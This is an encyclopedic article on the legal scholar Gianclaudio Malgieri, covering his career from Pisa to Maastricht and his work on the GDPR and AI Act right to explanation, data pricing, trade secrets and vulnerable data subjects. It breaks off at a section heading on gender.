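# Gianclaudio Malgieri: career and legal scholarship on data protection and AI

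## Career from Pisa to Maastricht

Gianclaudio Malgieri is an Italian legal scholar who works on data protection, artificial intelligence and fundamental rights. In 2026, Maastricht University in the Netherlands announced his appointment as Professor of AI, Data Governance and Fundamental Rights. He trained in Pisa and Brussels, then taught at EDHEC, a French business school, and at Leiden University. According to his most recent Leiden staff profile, *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, he has more than 100 publications.

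Most of that writing centres on three ideas. People should be able to get understandable information about decisions computers make about them. The law should treat vulnerability as something that circumstances add or take away, and no longer as a label on certain groups. Anyone who wants to use risky AI should assess and justify it first.

### Two laws and their vocabulary

Nearly all of this work concerns two EU regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. A *data subject* is the living person whom the data identify or could identify. A *controller* is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. When a bank scores loan applicants, the bank is the controller and each applicant is a data subject.

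Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. In a January 2020 press release from Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, *Protezione della privacy e impatto degli algoritmi*, Malgieri gave as examples large-scale processing of sensitive data, footage from surveillance cameras, and automated decisions based on an evaluation of someone's personality.

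The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. It bans a few uses, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems (such as some used in hiring or credit scoring), and sets much lighter requirements for the rest. The bank in the example can therefore fall under both laws, as a controller under the GDPR and as the user of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

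### Pisa and Brussels

Malgieri graduated in law from the University of Pisa in 2016, with a thesis on how to regulate profiling algorithms, the programs that score or sort people from their data. In 2017 he received the diploma of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a selective public institution in Pisa whose students also study for a university degree. His English biographies, including an older profile from Leiden University, call the Pisa degree an "LLM" and the Sant'Anna diploma a "JD". These labels can mislead, because an LLM is normally a postgraduate degree and a JD is the American first degree in law, whereas Malgieri's "LLM" is the ordinary Italian law degree. He was also a visiting student at the London School of Economics (2013), the World Trade Institute in Bern (2014), the École Normale Supérieure in Paris (2015) and Oxford (2018).

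At Sant'Anna he studied under Giovanni Comandé, a professor of comparative private law. They published two papers together in 2017, one of them on the right to understand automated decisions. In January 2020, after leaving Pisa, he still belonged to Sant'Anna's LiderLab and taught its courses for data protection officers, who monitor an organisation's GDPR compliance.

By then he was finishing a doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), in the Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) research group. His entry in a Belgian research database, researchportal.be's *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, dates his first VUB affiliation to 1 September 2016. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2020) scheduled his defence, titled "Data Subjects in the GDPR and the Protection of Vulnerable Individuals", for 31 August 2020, entirely online. His VUB profile, *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, confirms that he defended that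 month.

Paul De Hert, a VUB law professor and former co-director of LSTS, probably supervised Malgieri's doctorate. Researchportal.be lists the thesis under both names without identifying De Hert as the supervisor, but a doctoral thesis has only one author, and databases of this kind often list the supervisor beside the student. The two also co-wrote papers on data portability (the right to carry one's data from one service to another) in 2018, and on surveillance law and explainable AI in 2021.

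During his doctorate, Malgieri was also a practising lawyer and senior associate at a law firm, where he worked on software for GDPR compliance, according to a biography in *Generative AI* (2023), a page from the Brussels think tank CERRE. At the VUB, he led a work package of PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote legal and ethical guidelines for handling data in research.

### EDHEC and the papers with Bart Custers

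EDHEC hired Malgieri almost immediately after he defended his thesis. On 15 September 2020, the school's *New academic year 2020* (2020) announced nine new professors, including Malgieri as Associate Professor of Law at its Augmented Law Institute, a new centre for research on how technology changes law and legal practice. The release marks some of the nine as having arrived earlier that year, but not him, so he very likely started in September. He taught data protection, intellectual property, information technology law and business law.

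While still in Brussels, he began writing with Bart Custers, then associate professor and head of research at eLaw, Leiden University's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. They wrote about what happens when people pay for services with their data.

In *Pricing privacy*, Malgieri and Custers (2018) describe how companies treat customer data as a business asset and protect it, along with their profiling algorithms, through trade secrets. People hand over the data in return for "free" services or discounts, mostly without knowing what it is worth. Malgieri had argued in a talk the year before, *Pricing (big) data* (VideoLectures, 2017), that telling people the price of their data would give them a better sense of their power in the digital market. The GDPR contains no right to that information, so Malgieri and Custers proposed one.

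The proposal raises practical and moral problems. A single person's record is worth very little by itself, because most of the value comes from combining millions of records, and it is hard to say which figure a company ought to disclose. Putting a price on personal data can also encourage people to think of privacy as something to sell. Malgieri and Custers discussed both kinds of problem and granted that some were significant, but concluded that they should not outweigh the benefits of the new right. The VUB's record for *Pricing privacy* shows 117 citations in Scopus.

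Four years later, Custers and Malgieri (2022) made a similar moral worry their thesis, arguing in *Priceless data* that trade in personal data is at odds with the EU's fundamental right to data protection. They again targeted businesses that analyse, lease or sell their users' data, describing search engines and social media whose users provide data instead of paying a subscription.

Selling personal data like an ordinary good conflicts with the right to data protection. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone that right, and under the GDPR a person who has consented to processing can withdraw that consent at any time. Someone who sells a bicycle cannot ask for it back a month later. To give a buyer of data the same security, the seller would have to give up her right to withdraw consent, which the law does not allow.

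EU law is not entirely consistent on the point. A 2019 directive on contracts for digital content gives consumers remedies when they supply personal data in place of a price, but its preamble states that personal data are not a commodity. Both defenders of this trade and those who side with Custers and Malgieri against it can therefore cite the directive.

The two authors did change their position, at least on the trade itself. In 2018 they accepted the bargain as a fact of economic life and wanted to make it less lopsided. In 2022 they objected to the bargain. The right to know the value could survive this change, because a person can learn what a company earns from her data without agreeing to sell it. But the right would need a different justification. It was supposed to make people better informed parties to an exchange, which is a strange aim if the exchange conflicts with a fundamental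 right.

They seem to have kept the later view. Leiden University's publication list includes two joint pieces from 2024 that present it to national audiences. One is an Italian chapter whose title roughly means "data beyond commerce". The other is an article in a Dutch law journal that describes the right to data protection as *onbetaalbaar*, which means both "priceless" and "unaffordable".

### Leiden and Maastricht

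By 2024 the two men were colleagues. Malgieri moved to eLaw as associate professor in the second half of 2022 or, at the latest, the first days of 2023. *Priceless data*, published in July 2022, still placed him at EDHEC, while a January 2023 notice from Leiden University, *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed as Associate Editor of Computer Law & Security Review*, already placed him at eLaw. Autumn 2022 is the best guess, because the oldest item in Leiden's list of news about him concerns that year's Global Privacy Assembly, a meeting of data protection regulators held in October. Later profiles also list him as a member of eLaw's board.

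He had also been writing with people at Leiden other than Custers. In July 2022 he and Simone van der Hof published *The draft AI Act and children* on the Leiden Law Blog, a short critique of the draft then before the European Parliament. They objected, for example, that it banned AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age" without making clear whether that meant children, young adults or the elderly.

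Malgieri has kept a connection with EDHEC, whose page *Gianclaudio Malgieri* lists him as an affiliate researcher from Leiden. Other pages are out of date. The VUB profile still lists him as teaching at EDHEC, and CERRE's page, dated November 2023, describes him as a doctoral researcher more than three years after his defence.

Malgieri's newest post is his chair at Maastricht University. The university's advertisement, *Professor of Law in AI, Data Governance and Fundamental Rights*, set an application deadline of 5 May 2026 and interviews for 9 June, so he must have been appointed after that. The university's announcement, *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed Professor of AI, Data Governance and Fundamental Rights*, gives no starting day. It describes Leiden as his previous affiliation, so it is a better guide to his current post than his Leiden profile, which still lists him as an associate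 professor.

The chair is part of Maastricht's European Centre on Privacy and Cybersecurity (ECPC), within the department of European law. The centre trains students and working professionals through certification courses, in-company teaching and an Advanced Master in Privacy, Cybersecurity and Data Management. Malgieri will teach on the Advanced Master and on ordinary bachelor's and master's courses, and will lead research on fundamental rights, with attention to vulnerability and risk governance. The advertised job included the role of Academic Director of the Advanced Master, but the announcement mentions only teaching and course development, so it is unclear whether he has taken on that role.

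### The Brussels Privacy Hub

Malgieri kept ties to Brussels through all these moves. He has been a guest professor at the VUB and helped run its Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre that De Hert and Christopher Kuner, another data protection scholar, founded in 2014. The Hub hosts visiting academics and regulators, runs a summer academy on privacy law, and has worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on data protection in humanitarian aid.

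He coordinated the Hub's training from 2018 to 2020. He became co-director after September 2020, when EDHEC's detailed biography of him didn't mention the post, and apparently before 18 May 2022, when the Hub moved to a new website and froze the old one. The old site lists Kuner and Malgieri as co-directors and De Hert as a former co-director, which suggests that Malgieri replaced De Hert. Its governance and funding page still lists De Hert and Kuner as the board, but that page is probably older. *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, a biography on the website of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, also lists him as co-director while he was at EDHEC.

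He is now the Hub's honorary director. His older Leiden profile, which dates from after his promotion at the journal in January 2023, lists him as "Co-Director". The newer one, which includes publications from 2026, lists him as "Honorary Director", as does *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, his speaker biography for CPDP, a Brussels data protection conference.

In much of his work, Malgieri argues for heavier duties on companies that use data and AI, some of which fund the Brussels Privacy Hub. The Hub says Google has been its largest private donor. Microsoft, Mastercard and other firms have sponsored the annual symposium it organises with the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. The Hub takes donations as unrestricted gifts, refuses grants that limit its research, and gives sponsors no role in planning the symposium's programme.

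### Editing, ethics review and law reform

Malgieri's longest editorial commitment is to *Computer Law and Security Review*, a leading journal of law and technology. He spent three years on its editorial board before becoming an associate editor in January 2023, and his recent biographies list him as managing editor. In 2020, EDHEC also described him as a former deputy editor. Eight papers on his Leiden list appeared in the journal, three of them after he became an associate editor.

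Malgieri works as an external ethics expert for the European Commission. Applicants for EU research funding often plan to collect personal data, and outside experts check whether their plans meet ethical and data protection standards. Vrije Universiteit Brussel says he assesses research proposals, and Leiden adds that the projects come from Horizon, the EU's main research programme, and from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

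The biometrics project is closer to lawmaking. In June 2025 the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two bodies in which lawyers draft model rules and principles, appointed Malgieri as one of two reporters who jointly draft their Principles for the Governance of Biometrics. American Law Institute's *Co-Reporter Named for Principles for the Governance of Biometrics* (2025) names Nita Farahany of Duke University as the other. Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri Appointed Co-Rapporteur for International Project on Biometrics Governance* (2025) uses the European term, co-rapporteur. When the project began, The ALI Adviser reported that Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham would fill the European seat, which later went to Malgieri.

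Biometric technology includes face recognition, fingerprinting and systems that try to read behaviour or emotion. The reporters must decide when its use should be permissible at all. According to the European Law Institute's *ALI-ELI Project on Principles for the Governance of Biometrics*, this includes assessing whether the inferences such systems draw from bodily data are scientifically valid. They also need principles that make sense on both sides of the Atlantic, where definitions of biometric data are similar but approaches to privacy differ considerably. The result will be a book, due about two years after the June 2025 announcement. Its principles will not be binding and will matter only to the extent that legislators draw on them. Comandé, Malgieri's former teacher, sits on the project's consultative committee.

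Malgieri's largest editorial project so far is *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 728-page commentary that Hart published on 14 May 2026. He edited it with Gloria González Fuster of the VUB, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum. It covers complicated provisions article by article and broader matters, such as the Act's relation to the GDPR, by theme. Its 37 chapters, which Schweitzer Online's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* lists in full, come from academics, practising lawyers and people who helped draft the Act. The publisher keeps a companion website for later changes to the law.

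Custers contributed the chapter on predictive policing and facial recognition. Malgieri wrote the opening chapter, on the Act's objectives, and another on how it fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He and Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado co-wrote the chapter on Article 86, which deals with the right to an explanation. The two had won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award together in 2020.

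## The right to understand an automated decision

In 2017, before the AI Act existed, Malgieri joined a debate about whether the GDPR gives people a legal right to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. The chapter on Article 86 of the Act continues that debate.

The GDPR's text is ambiguous. Under Articles 13 and 14, controllers who collect personal data must tell people about any automated decision-making and its likely consequences, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 15, a person can ask for the same information at any time. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person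 can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, in the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret unclear articles, but they do not create obligations. So a bank that rejects a loan application might only have to tell the applicant that its scoring system considers income, debts and payment history, or it might have to tell her that it rejected her because of two missed payments.

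### The argument that no such right exists

In 2017, the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case for the narrow reading in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A bank can describe its system at any time, but it can give reasons for a specific decision only after making it. The researchers found no binding duty to give such reasons.

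Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not explanation, and the omission looks deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed including explanation in the binding article, but the negotiators left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 do not require an explanation of a decision either, because controllers owe the information in those articles when they collect the data, before there is a decision to explain.

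Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues to address, since a person can use it after a decision. They pointed out that its wording is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They also looked at how countries had applied a similar right under the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Germany, for example, let credit agencies keep their scoring formulas secret. But they admitted that the wording alone did not settle the matter, and that courts might one day require explanations as a safeguard under Article 22.

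The drafting history is their strongest evidence, but it mostly concerns Article 22. Their reading of Article 15 is weaker because a controller can explain more once it has made a decision, so the same words can reasonably require a fuller answer.

They warned that the GDPR could turn out "toothless" and proposed changes to the law. Later in 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Chris Russell, suggested a kind of explanation that companies could give without revealing how their models work. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they proposed telling people what would have had to be different, such as an income €5,000 higher, for them to get another result.

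### Legibility

Malgieri and Comandé replied in December 2017 with *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They observed that people affected by an algorithm often do not know about it and could not understand it if they did, and that with machine learning even the controller may not understand it. Publishing the code would solve only half of this problem. They therefore asked for "legibility", which combines transparency (the information is available) with comprehensibility (the person affected can make sense of it).

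Their legal argument depends on reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, and it has four premises. The first two widen the range of decisions covered. The first is that a decision can be "solely" automated even if a human nominally takes part, so a bank cannot avoid the rules by having a clerk click "approve" on every automated recommendation. The second is that "significant effects" can include price discrimination and manipulative marketing as well as refusals of credit or work.

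The third premise is that "meaningful information about the logic involved" should make legible both the system's *architecture*, meaning how it works, and its *implementation*, meaning how the controller uses it and with what consequences. The fourth is that trade secrets may limit what a person can see, but the law generally favours data protection when the two conflict.

Malgieri and Comandé also proposed a "legibility test" that controllers should use to check whether they are meeting their duty to inform. Because controllers would be testing themselves, the test's value depends on whether anyone else checks their answers.

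The main advantage of this reply is that it does not need Recital 71 to be binding. If the law lets someone contest a decision, it makes sense to read her right to information as a right to whatever she needs to contest it. But the third premise is less secure than it looks, because a bank could clearly describe both the architecture and the implementation of its system and still not tell a particular applicant why it rejected her.

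Selbst and Powles (2017) independently reached a similar reading in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They also thought the right was real, even though no provision has that name, and found it in Articles 13 to 15.

Article 22 lets national governments authorise automated decisions if they provide suitable safeguards. Malgieri compared their laws in a 2019 survey, *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States*. Nine countries had specific rules, most of which repeated the safeguards already in Article 22. France and Hungary went further and gave people a right to an explanation, while Slovenia required a kind of human rights impact assessment.

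The survey complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that legislators considered a right to explanation workable, but if the GDPR already gave that right, countries would have little reason to add it. Wachter and colleagues had made the same point about an older German law.

### Explanations in layers

By 2019 Malgieri thought the debate had become too narrow, because lawyers had mostly discussed the rights that the GDPR gives individuals. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), Kaminski and Malgieri observed that the GDPR also controls algorithms by making controllers examine their own systems, above all through the DPIA.

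Kaminski and Malgieri used the DPIA to connect them. A company can reuse what it wrote for the assessment to explain the system to the people the system affects. They also argued that the DPIA is one of the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires.

The conference version, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, group-level explanations, and a legal justification of the individual decision. It treats explanation as a circular process in which a company keeps returning to its assessment, not as a statement it writes once.

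Malgieri used insurance as an example in a January 2020 interview with the University of Pisa. Customers provide details such as their gender and date of birth, and an algorithm predicts how risky they are. He said customers have a right to understand this process and to be reassured that it does not discriminate.

Suppose an insurer quotes a 24-year-old driver €1,400 a year. In the general layer, the insurer would tell every applicant what data the model uses, what it predicts and how the prediction affects the price. In the group layer, it would explain how the model treats drivers under 25, or people from a certain neighbourhood, and what it found when it checked for discrimination. In the individual layer, it would tell this driver which factors raised her price and why the law allows the insurer to use them.

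The justification matters because an accurate explanation can describe an unlawful decision. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums. An insurer that told a man he was paying more because of his sex would be accurately explaining an illegal premium.

The group layer matters because a model can also discriminate indirectly, for example by using the type of car as a stand-in for gender. A single customer would have almost no chance of noticing this, because detecting it requires comparing the prices of many customers. The insurer can do that during the DPIA.

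Malgieri hoped the method would also reduce manipulation. He mentioned American women who had been victims of violence and then received advertisements for self-defence tools, which exploited their trauma.

This paper won Kaminski and Malgieri their 2020 award, as one of five winners, with a ceremony at the US Senate and a presentation to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. However, the paper is optimistic as a description of the law. The GDPR does not require companies to publish their DPIAs and does not mention explanations for groups. They seem to have been aware of this, since they called on controllers to use the DPIA in this way "consciously".

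### When the model resists explanation

All of these layers assume that someone can find out why the model produced its result. In 2021 Malgieri, Ronan Hamon, Paul De Hert and three others tested that assumption in *Impossible Explanations?*, a case study of a hypothetical hospital that uses a complex machine-learning model to diagnose COVID-19 automatically. They compared the explanations the GDPR seems to require with those that existing technical methods could provide.

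A model of this kind learns statistical patterns across a great many variables. Explanation tools can show which parts of the input influenced the result, but they generally cannot give a causal reason of the sort a doctor would give. If a tool highlights part of a lung scan, the patient learns which area influenced the result, but not what the model detected there or whether it was a sign of disease.

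Hamon, Malgieri and their co-authors concluded that no single form of explanation would suit every case. The form should depend on whether the explanation comes before or after the decision, whether the reader is an expert or a patient, how much detail is needed and how much is at stake. They also accepted that in some cases even the best available explanation might not be an adequate safeguard under Article 22.

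This is a substantial concession, because in 2017 a controller could apparently meet its duties by making its system legible. A controller whose system cannot be made legible must either rely on other safeguards or stop using it for such decisions. Malgieri takes up that problem in his later work on justifying AI in advance.

### Explanations without remedies

Critics of explanation rights have a more practical worry, which some call the "transparency fallacy". These rights make people feel they have a remedy, but most will never ask for an explanation. Those who do may not understand it, and those who understand it may lack the time or money to contest the decision. Hamon, Malgieri and their co-authors took this worry seriously too.

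A company also has a reason to choose the explanation that suits it. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), methods that explain a model's output after the fact are unsuitable when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Several explanations can fit the same decision, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether the company picked the most honest one.

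The layered model answers part of this objection. A regulator can examine a DPIA even if no customer asks for an explanation, and checking for discrimination can help people who don't know they were at risk. But the company still writes the DPIA, so the conflict of interest remains. The objection is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, which Malgieri had stopped doing by 2019. Explanations are still useful, because someone who wants to contest a decision first needs some idea of how the company reached it.

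### Trade secrets

Companies often object that explaining a decision would reveal a valuable algorithm to competitors or help customers cheat it. Malgieri worked on this conflict before he wrote about legibility, and his earlier position was more favorable to companies.

His Pisa thesis was mainly about trade secrets, although the university later described it as being about the regulation of profiling algorithms. In *Intellectual Privacy*, Malgieri (2016) proposed to "decontextualise" customer databases. Customers would have access to data closely tied to their biography, but companies could withhold what they had worked out from it, including forecasts, evaluations of behaviour and personalised prices, if disclosure could harm their interests. His article *Trade secrets v personal data*, published the same year, deals with the same balance between customers' access and companies' secrecy.

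Under that scheme, the young driver could see her date of birth and accident record in the insurer's files, but the insurer could refuse to show her its prediction of her risk, which she would need to challenge the price. This is hard to reconcile with a right to legible decisions. Malgieri already thought in 2016 that the law leaned towards data protection, but his paper with Comandé gave that preference much more practical force.

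### The Court of Justice decides

The EU Court of Justice ruled on both problems in February 2025. An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, had tried to get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. CK asked for information about the logic involved. The information she received showed a particularly high credit rating, which contradicted the assessment.

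This case illustrates why critics distrust explanations that companies write themselves. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the agency's account, CK needed the mathematical formula, an explanation of every value in it and details of at least 25 comparable cases. The agency claimed that its algorithm was a trade secret.

Before the judges decide a case like this, an Advocate General often gives them an independent, non-binding opinion. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, argued that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. He said the information had to be easy to understand, and complete enough for CK to check that the stated method had led to her result. But he did not think the agency had to hand over the algorithm, because a formula that only specialists can follow is not "meaningful".

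The CJEU largely agreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the controller actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The controller might comply by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

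If a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this review takes place in private. A country cannot give trade secrets priority in every case.

Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right to explanation. "Arguably" seems too cautious for decisions that fall under Article 22, because the Court based the right on Article 15, the provision that Wachter and colleagues had found hardest to dismiss, and tied it to the data of the person asking.

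The judgment largely supports Malgieri and Comandé. The Court requires information that is both relevant and intelligible, which is essentially what they call legibility, and its treatment of trade secrets is much closer to their 2017 position than to Malgieri's in 2016. An earlier judgment, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in December 2023, also supports their broad reading of Article 22. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score. But the Court did not adopt the architecture and implementation test or require group-level explanations.

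It is unclear how much Malgieri influenced any of this. Leiden University states that an Advocate General has cited him, but does not identify the opinion or the work. It could be Richard de la Tour's opinion, because its argument is so similar to Malgieri's, or Priit Pikamäe's opinion in the SCHUFA case, where he also discussed what people should learn about a credit score. The similarity is not enough to choose between them, and several other scholars had argued for the same reading.

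### What Article 86 adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the explicit right created by Article 86 of the AI Act. A person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

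Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act's right to an explanation does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer carefully considers a system's recommendation and makes her own decision, the applicant can still ask what part the system played. This right goes further than Malgieri and Comandé's reading of the GDPR, which they could extend only to cases where a human rubber-stamps the result.

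In other ways it is narrower. The list of high-risk systems includes those that price life and health insurance but not car insurance, so the 24-year-old driver would have to rely on the GDPR. The list also includes credit scoring, but a simple formula written entirely by humans may not count as AI. In CK's case, the phone company made the decision but a credit agency ran the system, so it is not obvious which of them would owe her the explanation.

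Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR covers many fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a human makes the final choice. Falletti and Gallese (2025) examine whether Article 86 can coexist with Article 22 of the GDPR as a remedy, and dividing decisions between them in this way is one way it could.

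The AI Act's heading for the article is "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". Wachter and colleagues could not find such a right in the GDPR, and its appearance in a later law gives some support to their view that legislators needed to state it explicitly. Kaminski and Malgieri's 2026 chapter is titled "The Right to Explanation".

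## Vulnerability as a legal concept

Malgieri's second main idea concerns people who lack the time, knowledge or confidence to act on an explanation, or whom a misuse of their data would hurt more than most. The GDPR contains very little about them. The phrase "vulnerable natural persons" appears only once, in Recital 75, which lists situations where processing can cause damage. The recital mentions children "in particular" but does not define the term.

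In *Vulnerable data subjects* (2020), Malgieri and Niklas tried to work out who else the phrase covers. Jędrzej Niklas was then at Cardiff University, and Malgieri was finishing his doctoral thesis on the same subject. Malgieri's 2023 book, *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*, very likely grew out of the thesis, because it follows the order of the thesis's title, discussing data subjects in general first and then vulnerable individuals.

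Malgieri and Niklas point out that "in particular" does not mean "only", so adults can be vulnerable too. The Article 29 Working Party, through which national data protection authorities issued joint guidance until 2018, had already listed employees, patients, asylum seekers, older people and people with mental illness as vulnerable. It also included anyone in an unequal relationship with the controller, which makes the list open-ended.

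### Everyone, some groups, or layers

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman holds that everyone is vulnerable, because all people can be hurt and depend on others. Her view avoids singling anyone out, but critics object that it hides the violence and injustice that particular groups suffer. It is also hard to use in law, because calling everyone vulnerable does not show who needs extra protection.

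The traditional alternative is to list vulnerable groups. EU legislation has at various times named pregnant workers, refugees, cyclists and households in energy poverty. Lists are easy to apply, but the label can stigmatise people and often goes to the wrong ones. A retired software engineer may be labelled vulnerable because of her age, while a 35-year-old with heavy debts is not.

Malgieri and Niklas prefer the theory of Florencia Luna, a bioethicist who describes vulnerability as *layers*. Everyone is vulnerable, but some people have more layers than others, and the layers change with status, time and place. A migrant worker in the Netherlands may be unable to read Dutch, have no savings and hold a permit that depends on her job. An interpreter removes the language layer but leaves the others. Some layers can also create new ones. If she loses the job, she may lose the permit and then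 her home. Luna thinks institutions should avoid making layers worse and remove or reduce them where they can.

Luna assesses each layer by how likely it is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. Article 24 of the GDPR similarly requires controllers to adapt their measures to "risks of varying likelihood and severity". Malgieri and Niklas see this match as a reason to read layers into the GDPR. The match shows that the two are compatible, but it is weak evidence that legislators had anything like layers in mind, because almost every method of risk assessment uses likelihood and severity.

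The European Court of Human Rights offers better support, since it already treats vulnerability as a matter of degree and attaches legal consequences to it. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), it held that planning authorities should give special consideration to the needs of Gypsies because of their vulnerable position as a minority. Malgieri and Niklas write that the court had never used the concept in cases about private life, but *Chapman* concerned private life and the home, so their point holds at most for data protection.

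### The average and the vulnerable data subject

The book contrasts the vulnerable data subject with an average one. Malgieri bases the average data subject on the average consumer in EU law, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The GDPR relies on this standard whenever it accepts informed consent, yet it also requires controllers to tell people about their rights, which assumes that people do not already know them. Winau (2024), in *Book review*, agrees with Malgieri that the average data subject is mostly unrealistic.

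In Malgieri's account, a person's vulnerability matters legally when there is both a significant imbalance of power between her and the controller and a higher risk to her rights. Faisal (2024) explains in *Book review* that the word "significant" keeps the category from covering everyone, since nearly all controllers know more than the people whose data they hold. Children and people with mental illness may meet the conditions by default, but whether employees and patients meet them depends on the context.

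A person may be vulnerable during the processing, because she cannot understand what she is agreeing to or cannot safely refuse. Malgieri and Niklas call this "decisional vulnerability". She may also be vulnerable to the outcome, because the processing is more likely to expose her to discrimination, manipulation or physical harm. Children are usually vulnerable in both ways, while an adult can understand a privacy notice and still face a greater risk of harm from the processing.

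### An employee asked for consent

The migrant worker's employer might ask its warehouse staff to consent to wristbands that track their movements. Even if an interpreter explained the form and she understood it, she might reasonably fear that she would lose her job, and with it her permit, if she refused. Her consent would not be free, and the employer could not rely on it.

Existing guidance leads to the same result without a theory of layers. Recital 43 rules out consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, and regulators apply this to employment. Layers are more useful for distinguishing between employees. A senior manager asked for a photograph for the company newsletter can probably refuse without consequences, so her consent may be valid. A rule based on the label "employee" would treat her the same as an employee who could not safely refuse.

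The employer could look for another legal basis. Article 6 lets a controller process data without consent for a legitimate interest, such as preventing accidents, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh it. Here, the worker's layers of vulnerability give her interests and rights more weight. If her rights prevail and no other legal basis applies, the employer may not start the tracking.

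Malgieri and Niklas argue that controllers should avoid relying on consent only where a person's vulnerability affects the decision itself. Someone with a stigmatised illness, for example, may be capable of deciding whether a hospital can reuse her records for a new purpose. Regulators recommend asking for her consent because misuse of the records could hurt her badly.

The employer would also need a DPIA, since regulators count vulnerable data subjects among nine signs of high-risk processing. To reduce pressure on staff, the employer might let them decline the wristband without their supervisors finding out. It might also regularly audit how managers use the data, to prevent discrimination. Article 35 requires the employer to seek the views of the workers or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". The European Commission had proposed making this compulsory, and the Parliament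 called that a disproportionate burden. If the employer cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing.

### Fairness and the self-defence advertisements

Recital 75, like the recital on explanations, cannot create obligations. Malgieri's work on fairness offers a firmer basis, because Article 5 of the GDPR is binding and requires controllers to process data fairly. In a 2020 conference paper, *The Concept of Fairness in the GDPR*, he interpreted fairness through its language and context. Malgieri and Niklas cite the paper alongside other papers on fairness as a limit on excessive imbalances between controllers and data subjects. On this reading, a controller that exploits someone's vulnerability breaches Article 5, even though the article does not mention vulnerability. Malgieri returned to fairness in 2025 with *Scalable Fairness*,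 whose subtitle describes fairness as "the legal tool against power".

Fairness is itself vague, and regulators would have to decide case by case which imbalances are excessive. But the fairness requirement applies whatever legal basis the controller uses, so regulators can use it against practices that valid consent would otherwise permit.

In 2020, Malgieri mentioned advertisements for self-defence tools that American women received after suffering violence. The women may have understood every privacy notice they saw, but they were still vulnerable to the outcome of the data processing because of what had happened to them combined with what the advertiser knew. A label such as "woman" or "victim" would describe this vulnerability poorly, because someone who has long since recovered might find the advertisement useful.

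According to Faisal, the book says a controller should ask whether it targets vulnerable people, whether its technique uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities, and whether it has the power to do this, for example through large-scale data mining. An advertiser that buys access to an audience of recent victims would have to answer yes to all three questions. Its interest in selling alarms would hardly outweigh the victims' interests, and the fairness principle would forbid the campaign.

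The case is harder when an automated system learns that people who visit certain websites click on these advertisements, without anyone at the company deciding to target victims. The company might have to collect even more sensitive information about the women to discover the pattern.

Malgieri addresses this difficulty in the book's eighth chapter. In Winau's summary, controllers should analyse the situations in which they are likely to process vulnerable people's data, but should not investigate each person to tailor protection to her. For example, a company that advertises self-defence tools can foresee that its audience will include victims. This answer works less well for products with no obvious connection to their buyers' vulnerabilities.

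### Gender

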